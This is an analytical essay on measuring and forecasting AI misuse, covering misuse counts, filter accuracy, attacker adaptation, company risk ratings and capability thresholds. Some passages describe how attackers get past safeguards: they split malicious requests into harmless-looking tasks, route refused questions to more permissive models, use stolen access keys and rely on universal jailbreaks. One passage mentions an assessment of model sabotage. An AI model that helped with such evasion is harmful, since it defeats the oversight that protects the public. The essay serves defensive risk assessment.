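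Research on forecasting doesn't settle whether splitting a question into parts makes estimates more accurate. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that it does in some cases, and other evidence that simple models match or beat complicated ones when data are scarce. This suggests splitting a question only as far as evidence exists for the parts. GovAI's three factors seem closer to that level of detail than SaferAI's ten.

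In the worm survey, two ways of estimating annual damage gave very different results for the same people. Halstead and Righetti took the respondents' chance of a $10 billion worm, assumed damage of $10 billion to $100 billion, and calculated an expected cost of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. Asked directly, the experts estimated annual damage at $15 billion and the superforecasters at $10 billion. The direct question also covers smaller and later worms, but that probably doesn't explain gaps of six and ten times, because Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to account for most of the harm. A company that asked only one of these questions would not have known how much the answer depended on the wording.

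SaferAI's researchers would like to ask for both direct and step-by-step estimates and use the direct ones to find unrealistic parts of their model, but say they have lacked the time and money. For now, the sensible course is to ask for both and investigate any large gap between them. A better test would use questions whose answers will become known. Before a trial like Active Site's, researchers could randomly assign half of the forecasters to predict the final success rate and the other half to predict the success rate at each step, multiply the second group's answers, and see which prediction came closer to the actual result. Nobody appears to have done this for AI misuse.

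### Attackers who choose and adapt

A deeper objection, which applies to both kinds of question, is that terrorists study the defences and pick the method most likely to work. In a 2008 review, the US National Research Council criticised the government's model of bioterrorism for treating terrorists' decisions as chance events.

The difference matters most when a company wants to know how much a safeguard reduces risk. Suppose a gang uses phishing in 60% of its attacks, stolen passwords in 30% and software flaws in 10%, and these methods succeed 10%, 8% and 5% of the time, so that 8.9% of all its attacks succeed. If the company blocks phishing completely and the model keeps everything else fixed, the success rate falls to 2.9%, a reduction of two-thirds. But if the gang switches entirely to stolen passwords, it will succeed 8% of the time, and the safeguard will reduce the risk by only a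 tenth.

Proponents of probability models reply that a probability can describe the defender's uncertainty about what the attacker will choose, without implying that the attacker acts at random. A detective can likewise put a 70% chance on a suspect having fled abroad. This answers the objection in principle, provided that the analyst estimates the probabilities again for each possible defence. A company that keeps the old 60%, 30% and 10% after blocking phishing makes the mistake that the Council described.

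Another reply is to model the attacker's choice by assuming that they pick the best remaining option. This requires knowing what the attacker wants and believes, and it can overstate the danger because many criminals stick to methods they know. In Green's experiments on real conflicts, game theorists predicted decisions no better than students did. Still, the two approaches together give a useful range. In the example, a gang succeeds 2.9% of the time if it never adapts and 8% if it adapts perfectly, so the company can treat these figures as limits and look for evidence of where real gangs fall between them. It could watch what banned users do next, or have people act out the gang's response.

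Real attackers change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Clop ransomware group, which used to both lock and steal victims' files and now increasingly only steals them. They conclude that modellers will have to keep updating their models and retiring old ones. Halstead and Righetti limit their calculation to the first major worm because they could not predict whether it would lead defenders to tighten security or inspire imitators. Some of their respondents expected skilled attackers to get around a company's safeguards by stealing its AI model and selling exploits to others.

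AI can also help software companies find and fix flaws before attackers use them, but users still have to install the fixes. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of common software install them within two weeks to three months. They therefore expect a more capable AI model to increase the risk from worms for the first few weeks or months after its release, but think the longer-term effect is unclear. An estimate of annual damage averages over these two periods and may not describe either one well.

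*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan et al., 2026) describes malware that has no fixed attack code and instead works out an attack for each target. According to Scientific American, the researchers built their prototype in an isolated virtual environment. GovAI's model deliberately excludes worms that rewrite themselves after release, and Halstead and Righetti note that such worms might do comparable harm without an elite exploit. If they are right, a company that tests its models only for elite exploits could miss the danger, and better estimates of capability, willingness and damage would not reveal the gap.

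## What misuse detected on deployed systems can show

The risk models from SaferAI and GovAI had to estimate how many people would misuse an AI model and how often. A company whose model is already in use has more direct evidence in its users' requests, the model's answers and its list of banned accounts. Outsiders see little of this. Companies publish selected cases and, occasionally, statistics about banned accounts, and readers can easily mistake either for a measure of how much misuse there is.

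### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated filters and company investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user had done with Anthropic's Claude models and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use.

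Of the accounts Anthropic banned, the researchers kept only those with enough detail to identify the techniques. Users banned after two or three requests probably left too little to study, so the sample probably contains too many persistent users. The finding that 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools may not hold for banned accounts in general.

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

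| Part | Maximum | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, links to known threats, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | A model able to enable the harm, and an interface that can automate actions |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential harm, as judged by filters and investigators |

The four-factor formula for expected damage multiplies its factors, so the total is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues added theirs instead because they wanted the score to draw attention to a dangerous account before anyone was hurt. For example, a user who clearly intends harm and has written working malware but has no known victim might score 30, 30 and 0, for a total of 60. A user who scores 20 on each part also totals 60. Multiplying the parts, each expressed as a fraction of its maximum, would have given the first user 0 and the second about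 0.22.

Adding up the parts works for an investigator deciding which account to look at first, but the total is not a probability. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of an attack, and an account that scores 60 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30. Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so nobody can check them with a Brier score. The parts also depend partly on judgement, since Claude itself graded each user's technical skill from the prompts and the tools used. Anthropic could test how consistent the scores are by having two investigators score the same accounts separately.

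### Why the share of higher-risk accounts rose

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. If each half contained roughly the same number of accounts, the increase is far too large to be due to chance. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it.

Better detection could even explain the whole rise. Suppose that 600 low-risk and 600 higher-risk attackers use the model in each half of the year. In the first half, the company detects 40% of the low-risk attackers (240) and 20% of the higher-risk ones (120), so a third of the accounts it studies are higher-risk. It then improves its filters and detects 51% of the higher-risk attackers (306) but still 40% of the low-risk ones. The higher-risk share rises to 56%, although the attackers have not changed. In this example,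 the detection rate for higher-risk attackers grows about two and a half times, and a smaller improvement would explain only part of the rise.

Better models could also raise the scores, because the vulnerability part depends on how much harm the model can enable. The same person making the same request might score higher with a newer Claude model. That would be a real increase in danger, but not evidence that more dangerous people were using the service.

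Guru and colleagues point out that, between the two halves, use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9%, while use for phishing fell 8.6%. This could reflect a real shift towards live attacks or a filter that had become better at noticing them. The next comparison will be harder because Anthropic has since expanded its filters to catch the techniques that go with high scores. Even if attackers behave as before, the next sample will probably contain a larger share of high-scoring accounts. Anthropic could separate the two causes by running one fixed version of its filters over traffic from both periods, if it has kept the traffic.

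The study also concludes that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but its evidence is a larger share of higher-risk accounts, which can rise even when their number falls. For example, if the company had studied 400 accounts in the first half and 200 in the second, the higher-risk accounts would have fallen from 134 to 112.

### Cases that companies choose to publish

Most published evidence consists of individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and fraud to weapons development. Anthropic says these cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

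Detected cases of misuse are good evidence of what attackers can do but poor evidence of how often they succeed. In one case, a French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and got inside at least 14 of them. Using one in three as the chance of success in a risk model could overstate it, because a company may publish only the most successful attacks. Suppose 100 such activists each have 42 targets, and 95 of them get into one organisation while five get into 14. The true success rate is about 4%, but it would look more than eight times as high if the company published only the five most successful cases.

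The cases also show why the number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of attackers. Two linked Iranian surveillance units used 16 Claude accounts, so counting accounts would overstate the number of attackers eightfold. In another case, a reseller used one account to pass on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, so counting accounts would understate the number at least twelvefold. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically and cycle through them to exploit free trials, which would inflate any count of accounts.

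A large operation may also do little harm. Anthropic banned an account that a French advertising agency had used to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers. Google found propagandists using Gemini, its AI model, to draft articles, but did not find those articles in circulation. A risk model that measured damage by the number of articles would badly overestimate it.

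Comparing companies' reports doesn't show how misuse differs between their products either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains three case studies on scams, four on covert influence operations and one on what OpenAI calls virtual targeting. Guru and colleagues studied only cyber activity. The two publications can't show whether OpenAI's users run more influence operations than Anthropic's, because each company chose what to write about.

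Unlike a company that sees only its own users, Google can find attacks that used another company's model, because its reports also draw on the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins for victims. In May it described criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, though it did not think the model was Gemini. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating, which human attackers would seldom include. But Google can draw this conclusion only when the code contains such traces, and an attacker who deletes them will look like one who did not use AI.

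One exercise in Anthropic's September publication comes closer to a systematic count. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped someone make a weapon. Because the company searched a defined group over a defined period, the figure is more informative than a list of striking cases. Multiplying it by 12 still would not give a yearly total, since many of the same projects would appear again the next month.

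### From flags to a count of malicious accounts

A company can start estimating how much misuse there is from its automated filters. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of them malicious. The filter catches 60% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 60 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 6% of the flags are correct.

The company sees only the 1,060 flags and has to estimate the number of malicious accounts from them. If it knows the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it subtracts 1,000 false alarms, divides the remaining 60 by the 60% detection rate and correctly gets 100 malicious accounts. If it believes the rate is 0.09%, it expects only 900 false alarms, attributes the other 160 flags to malicious accounts and estimates that there are about 267. If it believes the rate is 0.11%, it expects 1,100 false alarms, more than the total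 number of flags, and might conclude that nobody is misusing the service.

If the false-alarm rate is off by one account in 10,000, the estimate therefore more than doubles or falls to zero, and testing the filter may not reveal the error. If the company ran the filter on 100,000 accounts it knew to be innocent, it would get about 100 false alarms, give or take 10, so it could not tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.09%.

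Reading all 1,060 flagged accounts would help more. If the reviewers judge each one correctly, they find the 60 real cases and the false-alarm rate no longer matters. The company would still need to know what share of malicious accounts the filter catches, which it can't work out from the accounts it has caught. If it believes the share is 80%, it will estimate 75 malicious accounts, and if it believes 30%, it will estimate 200. It could read a random sample of unflagged accounts, but only 40 of the roughly 999,000 are malicious, so a sample of 10,000 would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none.

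A method that takes fewer resources is for staff to pose as attackers and count how many of their accounts the filter catches. The accuracy of the result depends on how closely they imitate real attackers. In one Iranian case in Anthropic's September publication, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Staff who made only openly malicious requests would overestimate how well the safeguards work.

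The company can also borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the first catch is the 60 malicious accounts that the filter found, and the second might be accounts that outsiders report. Anthropic receives such reports, and one led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. If outsiders report 20 malicious accounts and the filter had already caught 12 of them, the filter seems to catch 60%, so the total is about 100. The method assumes that the filter and the outsiders find accounts independently. If both mainly find careless attackers, 18 of the 20 might overlap, and the estimate would fall to 67 even if the true total were the same.

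### Misuse that a company cannot see

All these methods estimate misuse on one company's service, but attackers use more than one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a propaganda operation, probably Russian, appeared to be using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. When an operation is split this way, each provider might see only a part that looks harmless.

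Safeguards can prevent misuse, but they can also push it to systems where the developer can't detect it. In May 2026 Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, and that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Some of the virologists had links to military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. A fall in flagged biology requests at Anthropic could therefore mean that fewer people were trying to misuse AI, or that they had switched to other models.

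Open-weight models leave even less evidence, because people can run them on their own computers. One Claude user built Mali's state intelligence service a mass-surveillance platform that runs on local models. Anthropic banned the user, which stopped the development work but did not affect the platform.

AI companies miss some misuse on their own services. The virologists' platform used an arrangement under which the provider keeps no record of what customers send. The activist who targeted European politics used stolen access keys for a month, so the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. Stolen access is now bought and sold, and Google reported in September that attackers were stealing access to paid AI services (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*).

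Anthropic says it often sees influence operations while their organisers are still building them but can't see what happens once they go live, so it relies on outside research to judge their reach. Its records are therefore better evidence of how many operations are attempted than of how much damage each successful one causes.

### Eleven months without filters

Even a company with good monitoring can have gaps it doesn't know about. Anthropic uses filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that these filters had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned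 off both the blocking and the logging.

Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. For eleven months, the platforms would have produced no alerts whether or not anyone was misusing them, so the lack of alerts gave Anthropic no evidence about misuse (a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule).

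Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent on the platforms during the gap. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

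That conclusion is probably right, but the review was weakest where an attacker would have been best hidden. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a job testing the models for harmful answers would have given the necessary access. That attacker's conversations would have been among the 378, of which staff read only a random sample of 30. If 20 of the 378 had been real misuse, the sample would have had about an 18% chance of missing all of them. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with reviewing 133 million exchanges.

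Anthropic changed its risk estimate as well as its filters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that the company published a rating of "very low" for known chemical and biological weapons in February, and now thinks "low" would have been correct. The earlier estimate had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic also thinks it more likely than before that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". In the month it closed the gap, it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models, including one of its most capable, outside their assigned work.

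A premortem is well suited to finding gaps like this. The team could imagine that misuse went on for a year without a single alert and list the possible reasons, such as a filter that was off, a platform nobody had thought of, or customers whose data the company doesn't keep. Someone could then test each reason by sending a known harmful request through that route and checking whether an alert appeared.

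### Judging who is behind an account

Once a company has found a malicious account, it needs to know who is using it, because a student and a state intelligence service differ in what they want and how much damage they can do. Analysts used to treat technical skill as a strong clue. Breaking into dozens of organisations at once took many trained people, and mostly states could afford them. Anthropic now says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because an individual can have an AI system do much of the work.

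Suppose one in 20 of the hacking campaigns a company investigates belongs to a state. A few years ago, perhaps 60% of state campaigns and 2% of the others showed a high level of skill, so seeing that skill raised the chance that a state was responsible from 5% to 61%. If AI has since increased those shares to 80% and 40%, a high level of skill raises the chance only to about 10%. An analyst who still treats skill as strong evidence of a state will blame states for many attacks by individuals.

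Technical skill is also a weak indicator of how dangerous an account is. In Guru and colleagues' risk score, its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28. The number of techniques an account used was no better a guide. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users in the study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The espionage campaign stood out because its operators had built a system in which Claude carried out long sequences of steps with little human direction.

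ACH could help with this problem because it forces analysts to ask which clues still distinguish between explanations. One group in Anthropic's September publication was building software for a swarm of attack drones and had trained it on combat footage from Ukraine, so the obvious hypothesis is a Russian military programme. The group claimed to have funding from the defence ministry, but a freelancer might make the same claim to impress customers. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the group had done only ordinary freelance work, which is much more likely if the group was a small commercial team. Anthropic concluded that it was a commercial team, not a state body.

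Heuer's instruction to ask which evidence could be faked also helps here. An actor who drafted documents for a Chinese anti-torpedo system posed as a manufacturer in the US defence industry, and many of the other actors connected through servers abroad to hide where they were. An analyst should therefore give little weight to a stated employer or apparent location, and more to things that are hard to fake over months of work, such as the language of the prompts, the choice of targets and the format of the reports.

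In the trial with 50 analysts, ACH improved their ratings of clues but not their final answers. A company could therefore use the matrix to choose the clues, then combine them with a base rate to give each explanation a probability. Anthropic expresses some of its attributions in words, such as "medium confidence" that a contractor and not a Chinese state body ran one system for monitoring dissidents. If its analysts had written 65% for a contractor, 25% for a state body and 10% for anything else, someone could score the judgement if the truth emerged.

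Court cases, leaks or other investigators sometimes reveal the truth about a case of misuse. Anthropic's attribution of one espionage campaign is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Such agreement tests Anthropic's judgement only if the company recorded that judgement before reading anyone else's.

In biology cases, the harder question is often what the user intends. Anthropic describes five cases of research that could support weapons development and does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. It adds that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, because a careful one would hide it. The scientists may not know what their institute plans to do with the work. ACH helps analysts keep explanations like that in consideration, but no technique can choose between explanations if all the evidence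 fits every one of them.

### Forecasting the next quarter's detections

Companies could score forecasts of their own detections within months. A team might predict how many accounts the company will ban for fraud between January and March, how many of those accounts will be rated medium risk or higher, and how many banned operators will return within 30 days. Asking three questions each quarter about each of the seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's September publication would produce 84 scored forecasts a year. That is enough to start showing who forecasts well and whether the team's forecasts are usually too high or too low.

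The forecasts should have to beat a simple rule, such as "the same as last quarter" or an extension of the recent trend, because experts in earlier tournaments often failed to do so. Forecasters also should not decide which users to ban, since they could make their own forecasts come true.

Good scores would show that a team can predict how much misuse is detected, but not necessarily how much occurs. If the company improves its filter in February, the count will rise even if the number of attackers does not. The company could keep the old filter running without letting it block anything, and ask for forecasts of both counts. A rise in the old filter's count would be a better sign of a change in the attackers, although it might miss those who have learned to evade that filter.

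If the count falls far outside every forecaster's range, either the attackers or the monitoring has changed. Comparing forecasts with counts would have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the filters were recording nothing. The company's own teams and its testers accounted for 1,135 of the conversations that a later review flagged, or about 100 a month. Anyone who had forecast even a tenth of that figure would have noticed the problem.

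## What AI companies do now and what they could adopt

The largest AI companies publish long assessments of how people could misuse their models. They usually compare a model's abilities with a limit they have set, consult specialists and describe the remaining risk in words. The assessments contain some numbers, but outsiders can score almost none of them for accuracy. Forecasting its own alerts would be a new practice for Anthropic, and its risk policy does not require it.

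### Limits on what a model can do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second if a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of the few hundred leading specialists to develop a new weapon could use the model instead.

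Anthropic tested the first kind of ability in a trial described in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). Participants had two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People who had only the internet scored 25%. People who could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 would call for stronger safeguards. The 63% had a margin of error of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from 2 to 3, even if the 25% was exact. The trial could not show whether the model had reached the threshold, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them.

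OpenAI also acts when it cannot rule out a danger. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* separates Tracked Categories, such as cybersecurity, from Research Categories, for which the company is still developing threat models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable favours threats that a laboratory test can capture and could exclude threats that depend mostly on how many people choose to act.

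The framework's two main risk levels are High and Critical. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's best score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI then began to plan as though every new model could reach High. In August 2026, after further tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, and it slowed the release.

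A company can reasonably add safeguards when it "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous, even without a precise probability. Suppose stronger safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent $500 million of damage if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth buying if the chance of danger is above 1%, so the company doesn't need to know whether it is 10% or 60%. But "cannot rule out" could also describe a chance of 0.1%, and then the safeguards would cost more than they could be expected to save. Even a rough estimate would be enough to tell these cases apart.

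Google DeepMind's first cyber threshold requires an estimate of AI misuse. A model reaches the threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. A hacking test alone cannot show whether a model has reached the threshold, because someone also has to estimate how many attackers would use the help and how much their victims would lose.

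### Ratings in words and one forecast in numbers

In February Anthropic rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It had consulted Deloitte and SecureBio and drawn on an expert workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum.

These ratings have no numerical meaning. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that its risk reports "quantify risk", but the published ratings are words. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models (those that pursue harmful goals of their own) from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger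 "Model 2"*. It also decided that February's rating for known weapons should have been "low". Readers cannot tell whether either estimate rose by a fifth or tenfold.

The reasoning behind the ratings has the same problem. Anthropic argues that a catastrophe with a new weapon would require a well-resourced group to try to develop one, succeed and then use it, and that each step is plausible but the whole sequence is highly unlikely. A reader could reasonably call a step plausible whether its chance is 10% or 30%, but the whole sequence has a 0.1% chance if each step has a 10% chance, and a 2.7% chance, 27 times as high, if each has a 30% chance.

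Anthropic says it sometimes makes "rough estimates of expected damages" when choosing which threats to prioritise, and at other times reasons informally. It also gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or mild in the past, unless it has a specific reason to think AI will change the pattern. This approach uses base rates, although Anthropic does not publish them.

Anthropic has published one numerical forecast about its safeguards. It concerned universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work on nearly any request in a dangerous field. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would exist on one day in every five to ten, "or less". When it checked in February 2026, it knew of none in more than six months. It also admitted that it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that outside hackers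 and testers had found.

This is better practice than a verbal rating, because Anthropic stated a frequency and later checked it. But the words "or less" make the forecast an upper limit. Over 180 days, one day in ten is 18 days, so 17 days and none would both count as success. Anthropic therefore learned that it had not been too optimistic, but not whether it had been much too pessimistic. A forecast with a median of two days and a 90% range of 0 to 30 would have let it check for both errors.

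Another weakness of the forecast was that Anthropic expected its filters to be down only rarely. It wrote that it would treat any period when they were down and harmful questions got answers as similar to a period with a known jailbreak, but worse. When it published this, the filters on its contractor platforms had already been off for about nine months. Anthropic was sending test prompts to its own service and two cloud companies' platforms to check that its filters worked everywhere, but those tests did not reveal the gap.

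### What the Frontier Model Forum and the EU ask for

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on cyber threats covers most of a threat model. It advises companies to set out each step of an attack, write down their assumptions about attackers' skills and resources, and find the steps where AI would help most. It suggests historical cases, expert surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises as sources. It also advises them to connect each threat to a specific test and to update the model as attackers change their methods.

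The Forum does not ask for probabilities in its guidance. It acknowledges that a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood or severity of harm, measures risk more directly than a capability threshold does. But it considers risk thresholds hard to use reliably because future risks are very uncertain, and most companies use capability thresholds instead. It also notes that companies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded attackers, although these attackers may be able to do the most harm.

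The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write and model scenarios of how severe harm could happen, and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. They may express the estimate as a number, a score or a description such as "low".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes "a variety of structured processes" for identifying severe risks and developing scenarios and threat models. These could include the techniques intelligence analysts use, but the phrase doesn't commit OpenAI to any of them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like this one have served as a foundation for California's and New York's AI safety laws and the EU's AI Act. If companies began to publish scored forecasts, later laws might require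 them.

### How often trained analysts use the techniques

Requiring analysts to use structured analytic techniques does not guarantee that they will. For *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency and interviewed 15 of them. One in three reported never using the techniques. Artner and colleagues similarly found signs of a structured technique in only 18 of 63 intelligence reports.

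Coulthart compared analysts who used the techniques with those who did not. Training had the strongest association with use, at 0.41 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), with p = 0.001. Believing that the techniques were valuable had a weaker association of 0.23, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Time pressure had no significant association with use (p = 0.74).

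The survey cannot show that training caused the difference, because analysts who already liked the techniques may have signed up for more courses. With 80 people, it could also have missed a small effect of time pressure. Still, it is evidence against the common excuse that analysts would use the techniques if they had more time. An AI company that wants its staff to use a technique should probably teach it first and then show them whether it works. A scored record would help by letting staff see their own results.

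### Finding forecasters and paying for their time

Outside experts are hard to recruit. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its ransomware study, and nine took part. At that rate, a company that wanted 12 outside experts would have to approach about 57. Those who accept may also differ from those who decline, perhaps because they worry more about AI.

The workload probably puts people off. Each of SaferAI's experts faced about 50 estimates a round, with four numbers for each, so they had to supply about 200 numbers, with reasons, in each of two rounds. Covering all nine of SaferAI's scenarios this way would have required about 3,600 numbers from each expert.

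A company could run something much smaller. Suppose 12 forecasters answer 20 questions a quarter in two rounds and spend an hour on each question in each round:

12 × 20 × 2 × 1 = 480 hours

That is about one full-time post, or roughly three hours a week for each forecaster. Someone must also write the questions and later decide how they resolved, which adds 60 hours at three hours a question.

The company could reduce the forecasters' time from 480 hours to 336 by sending only the eight questions with the most disagreement to a second round. Halving the group to six would instead reduce the 480 hours to 240, and might lose little accuracy, since most of the gain from averaging in the ACH trial came from the first two or three people. An AI forecaster could also answer every question with little extra work, and the company could score it alongside the people.

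Cutting the number of questions would do more harm. Suppose two forecasters' Brier scores on a single question typically differ by about 0.15. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.07 between their averages over 20 independent questions, but only about 0.03 over 80. A company that asked 20 questions a quarter would therefore need about a year to learn which of its forecasters to trust, and longer if many questions depended on the same event.

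One staff position would add little to what companies already spend on assessing risk. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's first assessment of whether its own model might sabotage the company's work. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report. It concerned misaligned AI, not misuse, but it shows how much effort a company will put into an assessment that produces no forecast anyone can score. By August 2026 Anthropic's regular risk report had grown to 186 pages.

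### Obstacles and ways around them

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, because outsiders cannot forecast the misuse of a model they know nothing about. A company could begin with its own employees instead. Anthropic's policy commits it to sharing each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, so it could recruit 12 forecasters from that group. It could keep the questions private while they are sensitive and publish them with the scores a year later.

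Some forecasting questions would be dangerous to publish at any time. A terrorist could learn which step is hard and how to attempt it from a question like "Will a beginner using this model complete step four by this method?" Anthropic's programme that pays outside hackers to break its biological filters has a similar problem, so the hackers sign a confidentiality agreement and test against only eight set questions. A company could give a few vetted specialists its sensitive questions and a larger group its harmless ones, such as how many accounts it will ban for fraud. Disguising a sensitive question for the larger group would work less well, because forecasters who don't know what the step involves can't judge how hard it is.

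Release schedules leave little time for a careful procedure. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. OpenAI announced its conclusion about Critical cyber capabilities the day after reaching it, which left no time for two rounds of forecasts. A company can avoid this problem by collecting forecasts before a model is ready. In January, for example, it could ask forecasters how many hacking attempts it would detect in the three months after release if the next model passed a certain test. The forecasts would then be ready when the test result came in. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months whether or not it has a new model, so a quarterly round of forecasts would fit that cycle.

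Anthropic also changes its thresholds often. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and one redefined the threshold for new weapons. Someone forecasting in April whether the next model would reach that threshold could not have known which definition would count. Each forecasting question should therefore name the policy version it refers to.

Lawyers may object to putting any probability of harm in writing. After an attack, a victim's lawyer could show a jury that the company had estimated a 0.5% yearly chance of such an attack and released the model anyway. It is uncertain how courts would treat such a document. But a company that publishes a risk rating of "low" has also put a judgement in writing, and one that never estimated the risk may look careless. A record of scored forecasts could help the defence. If events the company put at 5% have happened about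 5% of the time, it can show that it was not playing down its risks.

The company could still reduce its exposure by starting with forecasts of detected misuse, which are less alarming than forecasts of deaths, and by agreeing on rules for keeping records before the first round. Legislators could also help by exempting forecasts from public records laws, as Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes for the information companies give the government about serious incidents. This would remove part of the danger, although a court could still order a company to hand over its forecasts.

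Companies would forecast better if they knew how much misuse their competitors detect, but privacy and competition law limit what they can tell each other. Anthropic already shares some intelligence about misuse with industry partners. An independent body could collect one figure from each company, such as accounts banned for fraud per million users, and report back only the median and the range. A company with a figure of 40 when the median is 90 would have a reason to find out whether fraudsters avoid it or its filters miss more of them. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as a fraud account.

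The last difficulty is that employees would be judging their own employer. Anthropic does not accept outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close relationships with its staff, but its own experts draft the risk reports, and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve them. They could overestimate or underestimate the risk, since people who build a model may overrate its abilities and also underrate the harm it does. The company can measure this bias by asking employees and outsiders the same questions. If the employees' forecasts of detected misuse are 20% too low on average and the outsiders' are 5% too low, the company will know how far to adjust the employees' estimates. Anonymous answers would also make it easier for a junior employee to disagree with an executive.

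### Outside reviewers

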